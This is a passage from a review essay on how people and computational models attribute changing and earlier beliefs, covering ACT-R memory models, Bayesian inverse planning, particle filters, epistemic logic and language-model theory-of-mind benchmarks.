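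| Nguyen and Gonzalez | Squares, moves and outcomes | How the observer infers the agent's goal; the training episodes | How well people predict moves and goals in easier and harder grids |

None of these models stores a sequence of beliefs. The models by Hiatt and Trafton and by Arslan and colleagues store events and work out a belief when asked, which is retrospective attribution. The times attached to events in the chocolate story are enough to work out what Murat believed before he looked through the window, but the researchers did not test their models with a question about prior beliefs.

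Arslan and colleagues also set the retrieval threshold to −5, so their simulated children could always recall every fact in the story. Activation determined which strategy the instance-based model used, but not which of Murat's beliefs it retrieved.

For this they used a simpler formula, B = ln(n/(1 − d)) − d × ln(L), where n is the number of times the program has stored or used a memory and L is the time since it first did so. The formula ignores when the later uses happened, which may be a reasonable shortcut for a strategy that someone has used many times. It would be a poor one for the Sally example, because it gives "basket", with one rehearsal, an activation of 0.24 and "box" 0.35, so the rehearsal would no longer give "basket" the higher activation.

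There still seems to be no published simulation that stores one person's successive beliefs, lets them compete in memory and compares the result with people's answers to questions about prior beliefs. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) describe the problem as competition between successive beliefs in memory, but they tested language models.

Such a study could test a prediction of the activation formula. If the observer in the Sally example waits another minute without rehearsing either belief, the two memories are 70 and 62 seconds old. The chance of retrieving "box" falls from 81% to about 53%, because the eight-second difference in their ages matters much less. Without other cues, observers should therefore make fewer mistakes about Sally's earlier belief after the delay and more about her current one. If they had replaced "basket" with "box" in memory when she changed her mind, waiting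 would not help them recall "basket".

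## Bayesian models of belief attribution

The ACT-R models of the Sally and chocolate stories start with a record of who saw what. Observers often have no such record and must infer what someone saw or believed from what she does. If Sally comes back and walks straight to the box, she probably knows about the move, even if nobody noticed her finding out. Bayesian models make this kind of inference by calculating how likely her behaviour would be under different combinations of beliefs and desires.

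### Planning in reverse

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed that people interpret others' actions by inverse planning. They assume that a person plans actions based on beliefs and desires, and they work backwards from what the person did to the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible. The 2009 model assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the world, so it could not represent a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption.

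Their main example is a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. As he leaves his office, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, although that truck never appears.

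To reach the same conclusion, the model needs a description of how the student's mind produces his actions.

1. **Seeing.** He sees whatever is in his line of sight.
2. **Updating.** He starts with a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks and revises it by Bayes' rule as he sees more.
3. **Acting.** Each truck has a utility, a number for how much he wants to eat there, and each step he takes costs a little. He tends to choose the action with the highest expected utility, given what he believes.

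Here, "tends to" means that the student chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β sets how reliably he picks the best option. In the first experiment, β = 2.5 best fitted people's judgements. At that value, he would choose an action worth one unit more than its only alternative about 92% of the time.

The observer then runs this description for many combinations of initial beliefs and desires, and checks how probable each one makes the student's path. In simplified form:

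P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

A hypothetical example with only four combinations, all equally likely at first, shows what happens when the student walks past the Korean truck.

| Favourite food | Expects the Mexican truck in the far spot? | Chance that he walks past the Korean truck | Probability after he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | 5% | 4% |
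| Korean | No | 5% | 4% |
| Mexican | Yes | 90% | 75% |
| Mexican | No | 20% | 17% |

The probability that he expects the Mexican truck rises from 50% to 79%, and the probability that he likes Mexican food best rises from 50% to 92%. The two inferences depend on each other. If the observer learned that he prefers Korean food, his walk would no longer be evidence of what he expected to find.

### How well the model predicts people's judgements

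In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of the student's path. They used seven-point scales to rate how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues made 78 animations and analysed 73, leaving out those in which the path made no sense for a rational student.

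In the second experiment, 176 people saw only a walker's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew how the walker ranked the carts by preference and that either of the top two might be closed. To locate the carts, they had to consider what the walker must have seen at each turn.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. In one, the agent always knows the truth, and in another, walking takes no effort. The third attributes no mental states to the agent and predicts ratings from cues such as whether the agent moved towards or away from a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

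| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue model's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within each. The full model also predicted some of the differences between scenes of the same general type, although this correlation was modest (0.28). The desire ratings and the second experiment are therefore stronger evidence that people use inverse planning than the belief ratings are. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, whereas the full model kept the same structure.

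The belief ratings are still useful here because people were judging what someone else had believed earlier. In many of the animations, the student had already looked around the corner and given up his initial belief by the time people rated it. But they were not told that belief and had to infer it from his route, so the ratings do not show how well people remember a belief they attributed earlier.

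Inverse planning also predicts when people stop watching someone they are learning from. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players in a treasure hunt could accept a small penalty to watch another player who knew which wizard had a hidden amulet. On one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, and the model predicted about three. With two more wizards on the map, it took longer to tell from the other player's route which wizard had the amulet, and people watched for seven steps, as the model predicted. Across all maps, the model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.83, and models that ignored the other player's goals did much worse.

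### Why a child might start with the wrong theory

The food-truck model has false beliefs built in. Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, asked how a child might come to adopt such a model, and whether it could be rational to begin without one. They compared two theories:

- **Copy theory:** Sally's belief always matches the toy's real location.
- **Perspective theory:** Sally's belief matches the real location if she could see the move. Otherwise she keeps her old belief, unless she finds out in some other way, which has probability γ.

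In both theories, Sally goes where she thinks the toy is, unless she wants something else. A child who uses the copy theory will fail the false-belief task, and one who uses the perspective theory will pass.

Unexpected actions are stronger evidence against the copy theory than against the perspective theory. If Sally goes to the basket, a copy theorist can only suppose that she didn't want the toy, whereas a perspective theorist who sees her go to the box can suppose that someone told her about the move.

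However, because γ could take any value, the perspective theory spreads its probability over many patterns of behaviour and gives less to each. Bayesian comparison automatically penalises this flexibility, an effect known as the Bayesian Occam's razor.

Goodman and colleagues simulated a child who sees repeated batches of 27 events. In 20 of them, someone sees an object move and looks in the right place. In six, the person misses the move but looks in the right place anyway, as parents often seem to. In one, the person misses the move and looks in the old place. The copy theory was more probable at first, but the perspective theory overtook it as the batches accumulated. With each theory's best-fitting parameters, one batch is about four times as probable under the perspective theory. That advantage multiplies with every batch, while the penalty for the perspective theory's extra parameter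 grows much more slowly.

The simulation shows that a rational learner could start with the copy theory and later abandon it. It doesn't show that children do, because Goodman and colleagues made up the batches. They acknowledge that their account needs data on what children actually see.

They also tested the theory with 45 children aged three and four. Each child heard two stories, predicted where the character in each would look, and then saw the outcome. Sally went to the old location in one story, while Billy went straight to the new location in the other, as if he were psychic.

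Fifteen children predicted the new location both times, and 20 predicted the old location both times. The other ten changed their prediction between stories, always after seeing an outcome that the copy theory could not easily explain. None of the children who began with the perspective theory's prediction abandoned it when Billy turned out to be "psychic". One of them explained, "I think he heard his sister going over there."

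The model predicted this one-way movement, which is hard to explain as a general tendency to change an answer after being wrong. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian learning in particular, because the instance-based ACT-R model also moves from simpler to more complex strategies after failure, and ten children are too few to distinguish between the two accounts.

### Filtering and smoothing

In the first food-truck experiment, people used later events to judge an earlier belief. Statisticians distinguish this from judging a belief as events happen. Let bₜ be the agent's belief at time t, and e₁, …, eₜ the evidence the observer has received by then.

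- **Filtering** works out P(bₜ | e₁, …, eₜ), the probability of each belief given the evidence so far.
- **Smoothing** works out P(bₜ | e₁, …, eₙ), where n is later than t, so it also uses evidence that arrived afterwards.

Filtering is used to answer a current-belief question, and smoothing to answer a prior-belief question if relevant evidence has appeared since the time in question. In the earlier example of two rumours about Sally, filtering gave the 65% chance that she now thinks "box", and smoothing gave the 65% chance that she first thought "basket".

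Some made-up numbers for the sunglasses experiment illustrate the difference. A woman wearing sunglasses faces two boxes while someone swaps their contents. The observer is 95% sure that the glasses are transparent, so filtering gives a 95% chance that she knows about the swap. Later the observer tries the glasses on, and they seem opaque. If opaque glasses always seem opaque, and transparent ones seem opaque 1% of the time (perhaps in bad light), the odds that they are transparent fall from 19 to 1 to 0.19 to 1. The chance that she knew about the swap when it happened is now 16%.

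Now suppose that the woman opens both boxes before anyone tries on the glasses. From then on, she knows where the objects are whether or not she saw the swap. There are two possible histories:

| Glasses | Her belief after the swap | Her belief after she opens the boxes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | New locations | New locations | 95% |
| Opaque | Old locations | New locations | 5% |

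An observer who filters and keeps only the latest estimate of her belief now has "new locations, 100%". Both histories lead to this estimate, so the observer can't tell from it which one happened. If the observer then learns for certain that the glasses are opaque, the estimate stays at 100%, which is correct for her current belief. But the observer cannot work out what she believed before she opened the boxes.

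Saving the old estimates would not be enough either. An observer who saved only a 95% probability that she knew about the swap would still give that answer after learning that her glasses were opaque. To answer correctly, the observer has to remember that she was wearing those glasses during the swap, or keep both possible histories and discard the one in which she saw it once the glasses turn out to be opaque. This fits the conjecture by Király and colleagues that people store an attributed belief together with its grounds.

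Keeping every possible history of a person's beliefs quickly becomes impractical. If a person could hold either of two beliefs at each of 20 moments, there would be about a million possible histories. A standard algorithm avoids listing them, though it still needs a record of the past. It stores an estimate of everything that matters at each moment, then works backwards, correcting each estimate to account for what came next.

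Baker and colleagues' equation for beliefs covers both filtering and smoothing, and their belief ratings required smoothing. By contrast, *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a filter, which estimates an agent's belief at each step from what has happened so far. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models how people use evidence found afterward to infer the mental states of someone they never saw, as when an open door suggests that somebody left in a hurry.

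### What exact inference leaves out

An observer who smooths perfectly never forgets. Evidence from an hour ago counts as much as it did when it arrived, unless the world may have changed since, and "basket" doesn't interfere with "box" in memory. An exact Bayesian model therefore predicts that people will answer a question about an earlier belief equally well after two seconds and after a day, and that the order of the evidence won't matter if Sally's belief stays the same. The model doesn't predict response times.

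Baker and colleagues present their model as an account of what people infer, and leave open how they infer it. They suggest that people might take a shortcut by first assuming that the student had no particular expectations, inferring his desires from the whole path, and then using those desires to infer what he originally believed. This would give similar answers with much less work, and people might take longer when they have to look back, but Baker and colleagues did not test the idea.

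Computational shortcuts can also bring order effects back. A particle filter replaces the full calculation with a small set of hypotheses, called particles. As each piece of evidence arrives, the filter weights every hypothesis by how well it explains that evidence, then draws a new set in proportion to those weights. This tends to duplicate good hypotheses and drop poor ones.

Suppose an observer tracks Sally's belief with four particles, two for "basket" and two for "box". One clue favours "basket" by four to one, and the next favours "box" by four to one. By Bayes' rule, the clues cancel out, leaving each belief at 50%. In the particle filter, the first clue gives "basket" 80% of the weight. When the filter draws four new particles, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all of them will be "basket". If so, the second clue has no effect because no "box" particles remain, and the observer stays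 certain of "basket". Averaged over all possible draws, the observer's final probability for "basket" is 62% in this order and 38% in the reverse order.

This primacy effect nearly disappears with hundreds of particles, because some "box" particles almost always survive the first draw. Other shortcuts favour recent evidence. For example, an observer who overestimates how often people change their minds will discount old clues too much.

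A particle filter can also represent earlier beliefs poorly. Each particle can carry a history of what Sally believed at every step, but after several rounds of resampling, all the particles may descend from one ancestor and share its early history. The observer will then seem sure of what Sally first believed, even if the evidence for it was weak.

In the sunglasses example, there is an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that none of four particles drawn at the time of the swap includes opaque glasses. The observer would then have to construct that possibility from memory after trying the glasses on. Perhaps 18-month-olds fail the task for a similar reason, but their choices can't show this.

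Particle filters and ACT-R predict different effects of delay. In ACT-R, the chance of retrieving an old belief depends on how much time has passed, even if nothing happens. A particle filter loses old possibilities only when it redraws its particles in response to new evidence. To test this difference, an experimenter could give participants either an empty minute or a minute full of new clues, then ask them what Sally believed at first.

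### Logic without probabilities

Dynamic epistemic logic also updates beliefs after each event, but in its basic form it records only what each person considers possible, not how probable they consider it. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, with arrows from each world to the worlds that each person considers possible there. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that her arrows reach. Arrows between events show what each person thinks may be happening. An update combines every world with every event that could occur in it.

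In the chocolate story, Ayla moves the chocolate from the drawer to the toy box while Murat secretly watches. Murat's arrow leads to the event that really happened. Ayla's arrow leads to an event in which she moves the chocolate unseen. From there, Murat's arrow leads to a third event, in which nothing happens. We find what Murat believes by following his arrow, which gives "toy box". We find what Ayla thinks he believes by following her arrow and then his, which gives "drawer". Each further level of belief adds another arrow to the path.

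The logic has more difficulty with changes of mind. In its simplest version, learning a fact deletes every possible world in which that fact is false. If Sally believes the marble is not in the box and Anne tells her that it is, this deletes every world Sally considered possible and leaves her with no coherent belief. More elaborate versions rank the worlds by plausibility, so that Sally can fall back on one she had thought unlikely. Even then, the updated record describes only what everyone believes now, so answering a question about prior beliefs requires keeping the earlier records too. Because the logic always gives the correct answer, it is a useful standard for judging people's answers, but it does not explain their mistakes.

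### Beyond hand-built worlds

Before the food-truck model can infer anything, a researcher has to describe the campus, the walls, the possible arrangements of trucks and the student's possible desires. A sceptic could reasonably say that most of the intelligence is in this description. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped build the food-truck model, make the related objection that each such model captures how people reason about one kind of agent in one kind of task, rather than theory of mind itself. The two theories in the 2006 false-belief study are more general, but each has a fixed set of variables, so a situation with more people needs a new model.

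Memo is a small programming language for describing minds. Its basic commands include "knows", "thinks", "wants" and "chooses", which programmers can combine for any number of people and nest to any depth. It also rejects some programs that describe impossible minds. For example, if Zoe is looking for Ali and doesn't know which bar he is in, memo rejects a program that sends her straight to the right one. A natural way of writing the same story in a general-purpose language for probability models predicts that they will almost certainly meet.

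Removing "thinks" from memo leaves a language that cannot represent false beliefs. When a sweet box really holds a pencil, a program in this reduced language predicts that a friend who has not looked inside will expect a pencil, which is also what three-year-olds predict. Chandra and colleagues suggest that children might choose between such languages much as Goodman's simulated child chose between two theories, but they have not modelled this.

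Each situation still needs its own program, but a language model can now write it, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Chandra and colleagues gave a language model the manual for memo and a story about Travis, who lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The question was whether Travis thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model wrote a program that listed the campuses and estimated how attractive it would be to drive, take a train or fly to each. The program's answer was that he probably doesn't, because Irvine is close enough to drive to. This shows that the method can work, but Chandra and colleagues did not compare its answers with people's.

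LIRAS, described in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), has had a harder test. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that can read images, turns the instructions and pictures into a description of the world and the agent. A separate program then does the inverse planning. Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the original food-truck animations and compared its answers with people's average ratings.

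| System | Correlation for beliefs | Correlation for desires |
|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Same descriptions, but the language model does the inference | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that the language model could not draw the right conclusions from its own description of the situation, even though that description was good enough for inverse planning to work. LIRAS did about as well as the hand-built model on beliefs but worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91), though the two analyses used slightly different sets of animations.

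LIRAS also worked with new rules. In a maze game where players need keys to reach gems, Ying and colleagues changed a sentence in the instructions so that each key could open several doors. LIRAS's correlation with people's judgements of the player's goal was 0.75, compared with 0.52 for o3, but o3 did slightly better than LIRAS on two other versions of the game.

This only partly answers the objection. LIRAS processes its pictures one grid square at a time, and Ying and colleagues had to specify the possible actions, which people usually work out for themselves.

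### Letting the language model estimate the probabilities

Other systems avoid formal descriptions of the world. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of particle filter whose particles are sentences. At each step of a story, a language model writes four hypotheses about what a character thinks and weights each by how likely the character's next action would be if that hypothesis were true. The system resamples the hypotheses when a few have most of the weight, and rewords them if they become too similar.

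On a set of rewritten Sally-style stories, this method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 59.5% to 76%. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 84.5% on false beliefs but fell from 80.5% to 67.5% on true beliefs, so the method may have made the model too likely to treat characters as mistaken.

The system keeps a summary of the character's beliefs at every step, which should help with prior-belief questions. But it weights the hypotheses for each step using only the story up to that point. If the story later revealed that the character's glasses were opaque, the summary for the time of the swap would still describe her as having seen it.

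AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with the last moment of the story and as few mental states as possible, and uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. If the answer remains too uncertain, the system adds an earlier moment or another mental state, such as a goal. Across five sets of test questions, it averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. A version in which the researchers specified the models by hand averaged 82.7%, so automating that step lowered the average by less than two percentage points. Developers have since released much stronger language models than GPT-4o and o3, so AutoToM's advantage over a language model alone may now be smaller.

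Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that always used every moment in the story. It was slower and less accurate, which they attribute to irrelevant and distracting information. Extra evidence cannot make a Bayesian observer less accurate on average if its probabilities are correct, so the loss of accuracy must come from the approximations. The most likely reason is that the language model makes some error whenever it estimates a probability, and a longer history requires more estimates.

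## Tests of language models on beliefs that change

A person who hears that Sally has changed her mind may forget what she thought before. *When Context Changes* (2026) points out that a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, still has access to both the earlier statement and the updated one while it works. However, the model can still pick the wrong one. In their DToM-Track test, Nguyen and colleagues found that six language models could usually identify what a character believed after a change of mind, but seldom what the character had believed before it.

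### Dialogues with a planned change of mind

Nguyen and colleagues had one language model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, write the dialogues by playing both characters.

1. The model invents two characters with different roles and private information. It also plans at least one change of mind, usually between turns 4 and 8 of a ten-turn conversation.
2. The characters take turns to speak. Before each line, the model writes the speaker's "inner speech", such as "I believe that...", which the other character does not see.
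3. At the planned turn, the model receives an instruction to replace the old belief with the new one and to signal the change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "Wait".
4. A language model checks that the planned changes appear in the dialogue and that each question has one clear answer. The researchers discard whatever fails.

In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for an anniversary dinner and assumes same-day booking is possible. At turn 4, Alex learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The prior-belief question is what Alex believed before turn 4, and "24-hour notice required" is one of the wrong options.

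The final set has 5,794 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%.

| What the question asks | Number of questions | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the character's mind changed | 591 | 67.5% | 47.2%, 77.8% |
| Current belief, after the change | 527 | 63.9% | 55.0%, 71.3% |
| Belief at a particular turn | 1,807 | 50.1% | 30.2%, 65.5% |
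| Second-order belief | 768 | 47.2% | 34.0%, 62.0% |
| False belief | 1,761 | 44.7% | 34.0%, 59.2% |
| Prior belief, before the change | 340 | 27.7% | 12.1%, 40.9% |

Every model did worse on questions about prior beliefs than on any other type. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to recency and interference, with the new belief making the old one harder to recall. They cite research on list recall as well as the belief-adjustment model, although the latter describes how people weigh evidence, not how they retrieve an earlier judgement.

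They are only partly right to argue that the problem is not simply one of size. It does persist in larger models, but it is less severe. The two smallest models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, scored 12.1% and 15.6% on prior beliefs, while LLaMA 3.3-70B and Mistral Large scored about 40%. The gap between scores on current and prior beliefs was 46 and 39 points for the two small models, and 30 and 26 for the two large ones. LLaMA 3.3-70B may also have had an advantage, since a closely related model wrote the dialogues.

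"Belief" is a loose label here, because only a fifth of the questions in the whole set are about beliefs in the ordinary sense. The rest are about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. If the 340 prior-belief questions have the same mix, about 67 of them are about beliefs in that sense.

### Scores below chance

A model that guessed at random would get about 85 of the 340 prior-belief questions right, and rarely fewer than 69. LLaMA 3.1-8B got about 41 right and LLaMA 3.2-3B about 53. Something other than ignorance must have biased these models towards wrong answers.

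The most likely wrong answer is the new belief. If a model chooses the new belief on a proportion p of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest, its accuracy will be (1 − p)/4. A score of 12.1% would then mean that it chose the new belief, rather than guessing, on about half the questions.

Similarly, the average of 27.7% is about what guessing would produce, but it doesn't show that the models guessed. A model that correctly gave the old belief 28% of the time and the new one otherwise would get the same score. Counting how often each model chose the new belief would settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues report only accuracy. Some models also tend to choose particular answer letters, which would lower their scores if the correct answers seldom had those letters.

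Even if the models did choose the new belief, recency would be only one possible reason. In the restaurant story, as in Sally's, the new belief is true, so the models may simply have reported what was true. The old belief may also have been harder to find in the text, because the procedure required the character to signal the change aloud but not to have stated the old belief aloud earlier. The filter checked that each question was answerable, but not that questions about old and new beliefs were equally easy.

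The filter was also fairly lenient about unplanned changes. It kept a dialogue if the checker found every planned change and its F1 score, which combines missed changes and false alarms, was above 0.5. A dialogue could pass with almost two extra changes for each planned one. In such a dialogue, "before the change" could be ambiguous.

Nguyen and colleagues always put the new belief later in the conversation than the old one. An experimenter could test whether recency causes the errors by telling some of the stories out of order, with a flashback at the end that reveals what Alex used to think. If recency is the cause, models should do well on the prior belief and badly on the current one in those stories. Nguyen and colleagues also did not give the questions to people, so their results do not show whether people would find prior beliefs hard in these dialogues.

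### Competition between old and new facts

Psychologists distinguish retroactive interference, in which new information makes old information harder to recall, from proactive interference, in which old information disrupts new information. The explanation Nguyen and colleagues give for their results involves retroactive interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) measured both kinds in 39 language models, using plain facts instead of beliefs.

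Each model read a long list that assigned values to 46 categories and then kept changing them. The value for "visual art", for example, might start as "impressionism" and later become "baroque". The model then had to give either the first value or the latest one for each category.

| Values per category | Correct when asked for the first value | Correct when asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
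| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

Across the whole range, all 39 models did better on first values than on latest ones. This is the opposite of the DToM-Track result and of the usual finding when people learn word pairs. *Unable to Forget* (2025) had already found that models asked for the latest value often return an earlier one, and that the values they wrongly return come from further back as updates accumulate. Language models therefore have no general tendency to favour whatever they read last.

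The top row of the table also counts against the interference explanation. With only three values per category, the average model made few mistakes in either direction. One change of mind in a ten-turn conversation should cause less competition than three values do, yet accuracy on prior beliefs averaged 27.7%.

The explanation is more plausible for the two models that scored below chance. With three values per category, LLaMA 3.1-8B gave the correct first value only 59% of the time, and LLaMA 3.2-3B never did. Across models, wrong answers at this level tended to come from late in the list. But LLaMA 3.2-3B got 76% of first values right with 300 values per category, so something other than interference must have contributed to its failure with three.

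Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because these networks process each word using the words before it but not those after it, so the earliest words can influence everything that follows. They did not examine the models' internal activity to test this. Their experiment also did not involve beliefs, so applying its results to attributed beliefs is an extrapolation.

### Following a character through five scenes

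A larger test, DynToM, does include a human comparison. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, used GPT-4-Turbo to write 1,100 stories of five scenes each. In one, John thinks his colleague Beverly looks down on him because he has less formal education. After she praises his demonstration of some machinery, he believes she respects his skills. Four people rated the characters' changing mental states, the scenes and the questions, and the researchers discarded or regenerated those with low ratings.

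The 78,100 questions cover beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. Some ask about one scene, and others ask whether something changed between two scenes, what caused the change, or how it developed over the whole story. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that each question has seven or eight options, so guessing would score about 13%.

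Ten graduate students correctly answered 77.7% of a sample of 23,430 questions. The ten models averaged 33.0%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 64.0%. The table gives the results for questions about beliefs.

| | Belief in one scene | Changes in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Average of ten models | 41.7% | 25.8% |

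The results in the first column are relevant to DToM-Track. If John has changed his mind by the end of the story, a question about what he believed in scene 1 is in effect a prior-belief question, and the wrong options include his beliefs from later scenes. GPT-4o still answered about four in five questions about a single scene correctly, so it must often have picked out a belief that the character had since given up. Naming the scene may have helped, much as a cue linked to only one memory helps retrieval in ACT-R. However, Xiao and colleagues do not separate questions about early scenes from questions about the last one, where the belief is still current.

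GPT-4o had much more trouble with changes, especially in the middle of a story. When Xiao and colleagues lengthened the stories to seven scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy was 56% for changes between the first two scenes, 26% between the third and fourth, and 34% between the last two. A simple recency effect would have made the last change the easiest.

When they then removed everything after the fourth scene, accuracy on the change between the third and fourth scenes rose from 26% to 47%. This is the closest these tests come to an experiment on retroactive interference, because removing the later material made the earlier change easier to identify. But it also shortened the text and left the fourth scene at the end, and either of these might explain the improvement.

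Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 64.0% to 61.1%, while Qwen2-72B's rose from 48.5% to 51.3%. Xiao and colleagues found that models often analysed each scene at length but failed to compare the scenes.

The human baseline is probably too low. On questions about what a character did in a single scene, the graduate students scored 76.7% and GPT-4o scored 95.1%. Graduate students can surely find an action in a short scene, so fatigue or inattention may have lowered their scores. More careful readers would probably have had a larger lead over the models on questions about change.

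### A dated record of mental states

If old and new beliefs compete when a model answers, recording when each belief was held might help. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such a record in *EvolvTrip*, using questions about characters in 20 classic books. GPT-4o went through each section of the plot and listed what the characters believed, wanted, felt and intended, labelling each entry with the section number. When a character changed, GPT-4o updated the record and marked the transition. Models that used the record therefore did not have to infer earlier mental states when answering.

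Sixteen models answered 2,539 multiple-choice questions with and without the record. When the prompt included only the current section of the plot, the record raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Qwen3-14B improved the most, from 58.0% to 63.5%. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B, did not improve.

A record should matter more when there is more history to follow. But when the prompt also contained summaries of earlier sections, the average gain was only about 2.3 points. (Two models have identical scores in every column of these results, so one set may be a copying error.)

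Yang and colleagues also trained three small models to write out the relevant entries of the record before answering. On five books not used in training, accuracy was about 2 to 4 points higher than after training on the answers alone.

It is less clear that the dates helped. Yang and colleagues did not test the same record without dates, so the gain may have come from spelling out the characters' mental states. GPT-4o also wrote both the questions and the record from the same material, including the characters' private thoughts, so some entries may have come close to giving the answer away. A dated record should be most useful for questions about beliefs that characters had abandoned, but these questions asked about their states in the current section.

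### What reasoning models add

Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave psychological tests to several of these models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude, whose reasoning they could switch on or off.

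All the models, including Claude with reasoning off, answered every first-order Sally question correctly. On 14 questions about altered stories, where a familiar answer might be wrong, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

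De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. The shoebox answer fits this well, though 14 questions are too few to establish it. Reasoning did not help with every altered story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns, but every model failed the questions about this story. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

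De Haan and colleagues also examined other models' results on the rewritten Sally-style stories that Kim and colleagues used to test their particle filter. The results show the same tendency on a larger scale.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
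| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini answered almost all questions about false beliefs correctly, but only because it treated more characters as mistaken, and its average score did not change. A test with only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. More reasoning effort did raise o1's average, mainly because it answered questions about true beliefs better.

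The FANToM test gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.4% on it, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o, which supports the idea that reasoning makes answers more consistent. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved performance. The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task.

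None of these results comes from asking reasoning models about a belief a character has given up. The closest evidence comes from Chattaraj and Raj's lists of changing facts, where reasoning models recalled the first values better than other models did, but not the latest values. The most extreme case was o1, which ranked first of the 39 models on first values and 35th on latest values. If this carried over to beliefs, o1 would have more trouble with current beliefs than with prior ones, the opposite of the DToM-Track pattern.

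### Results from newer models

The DToM-Track models were small or old by late 2026, and their scores are a poor guide to how well their successors would perform. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a comparison on a false-belief task with coloured containers, like the story about Vicki's violin. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six DToM-Track models, assigned it only 12% to 35%. The task concerns a single belief that does not change, so GPT-5's success does not show how well it would recall an earlier belief.

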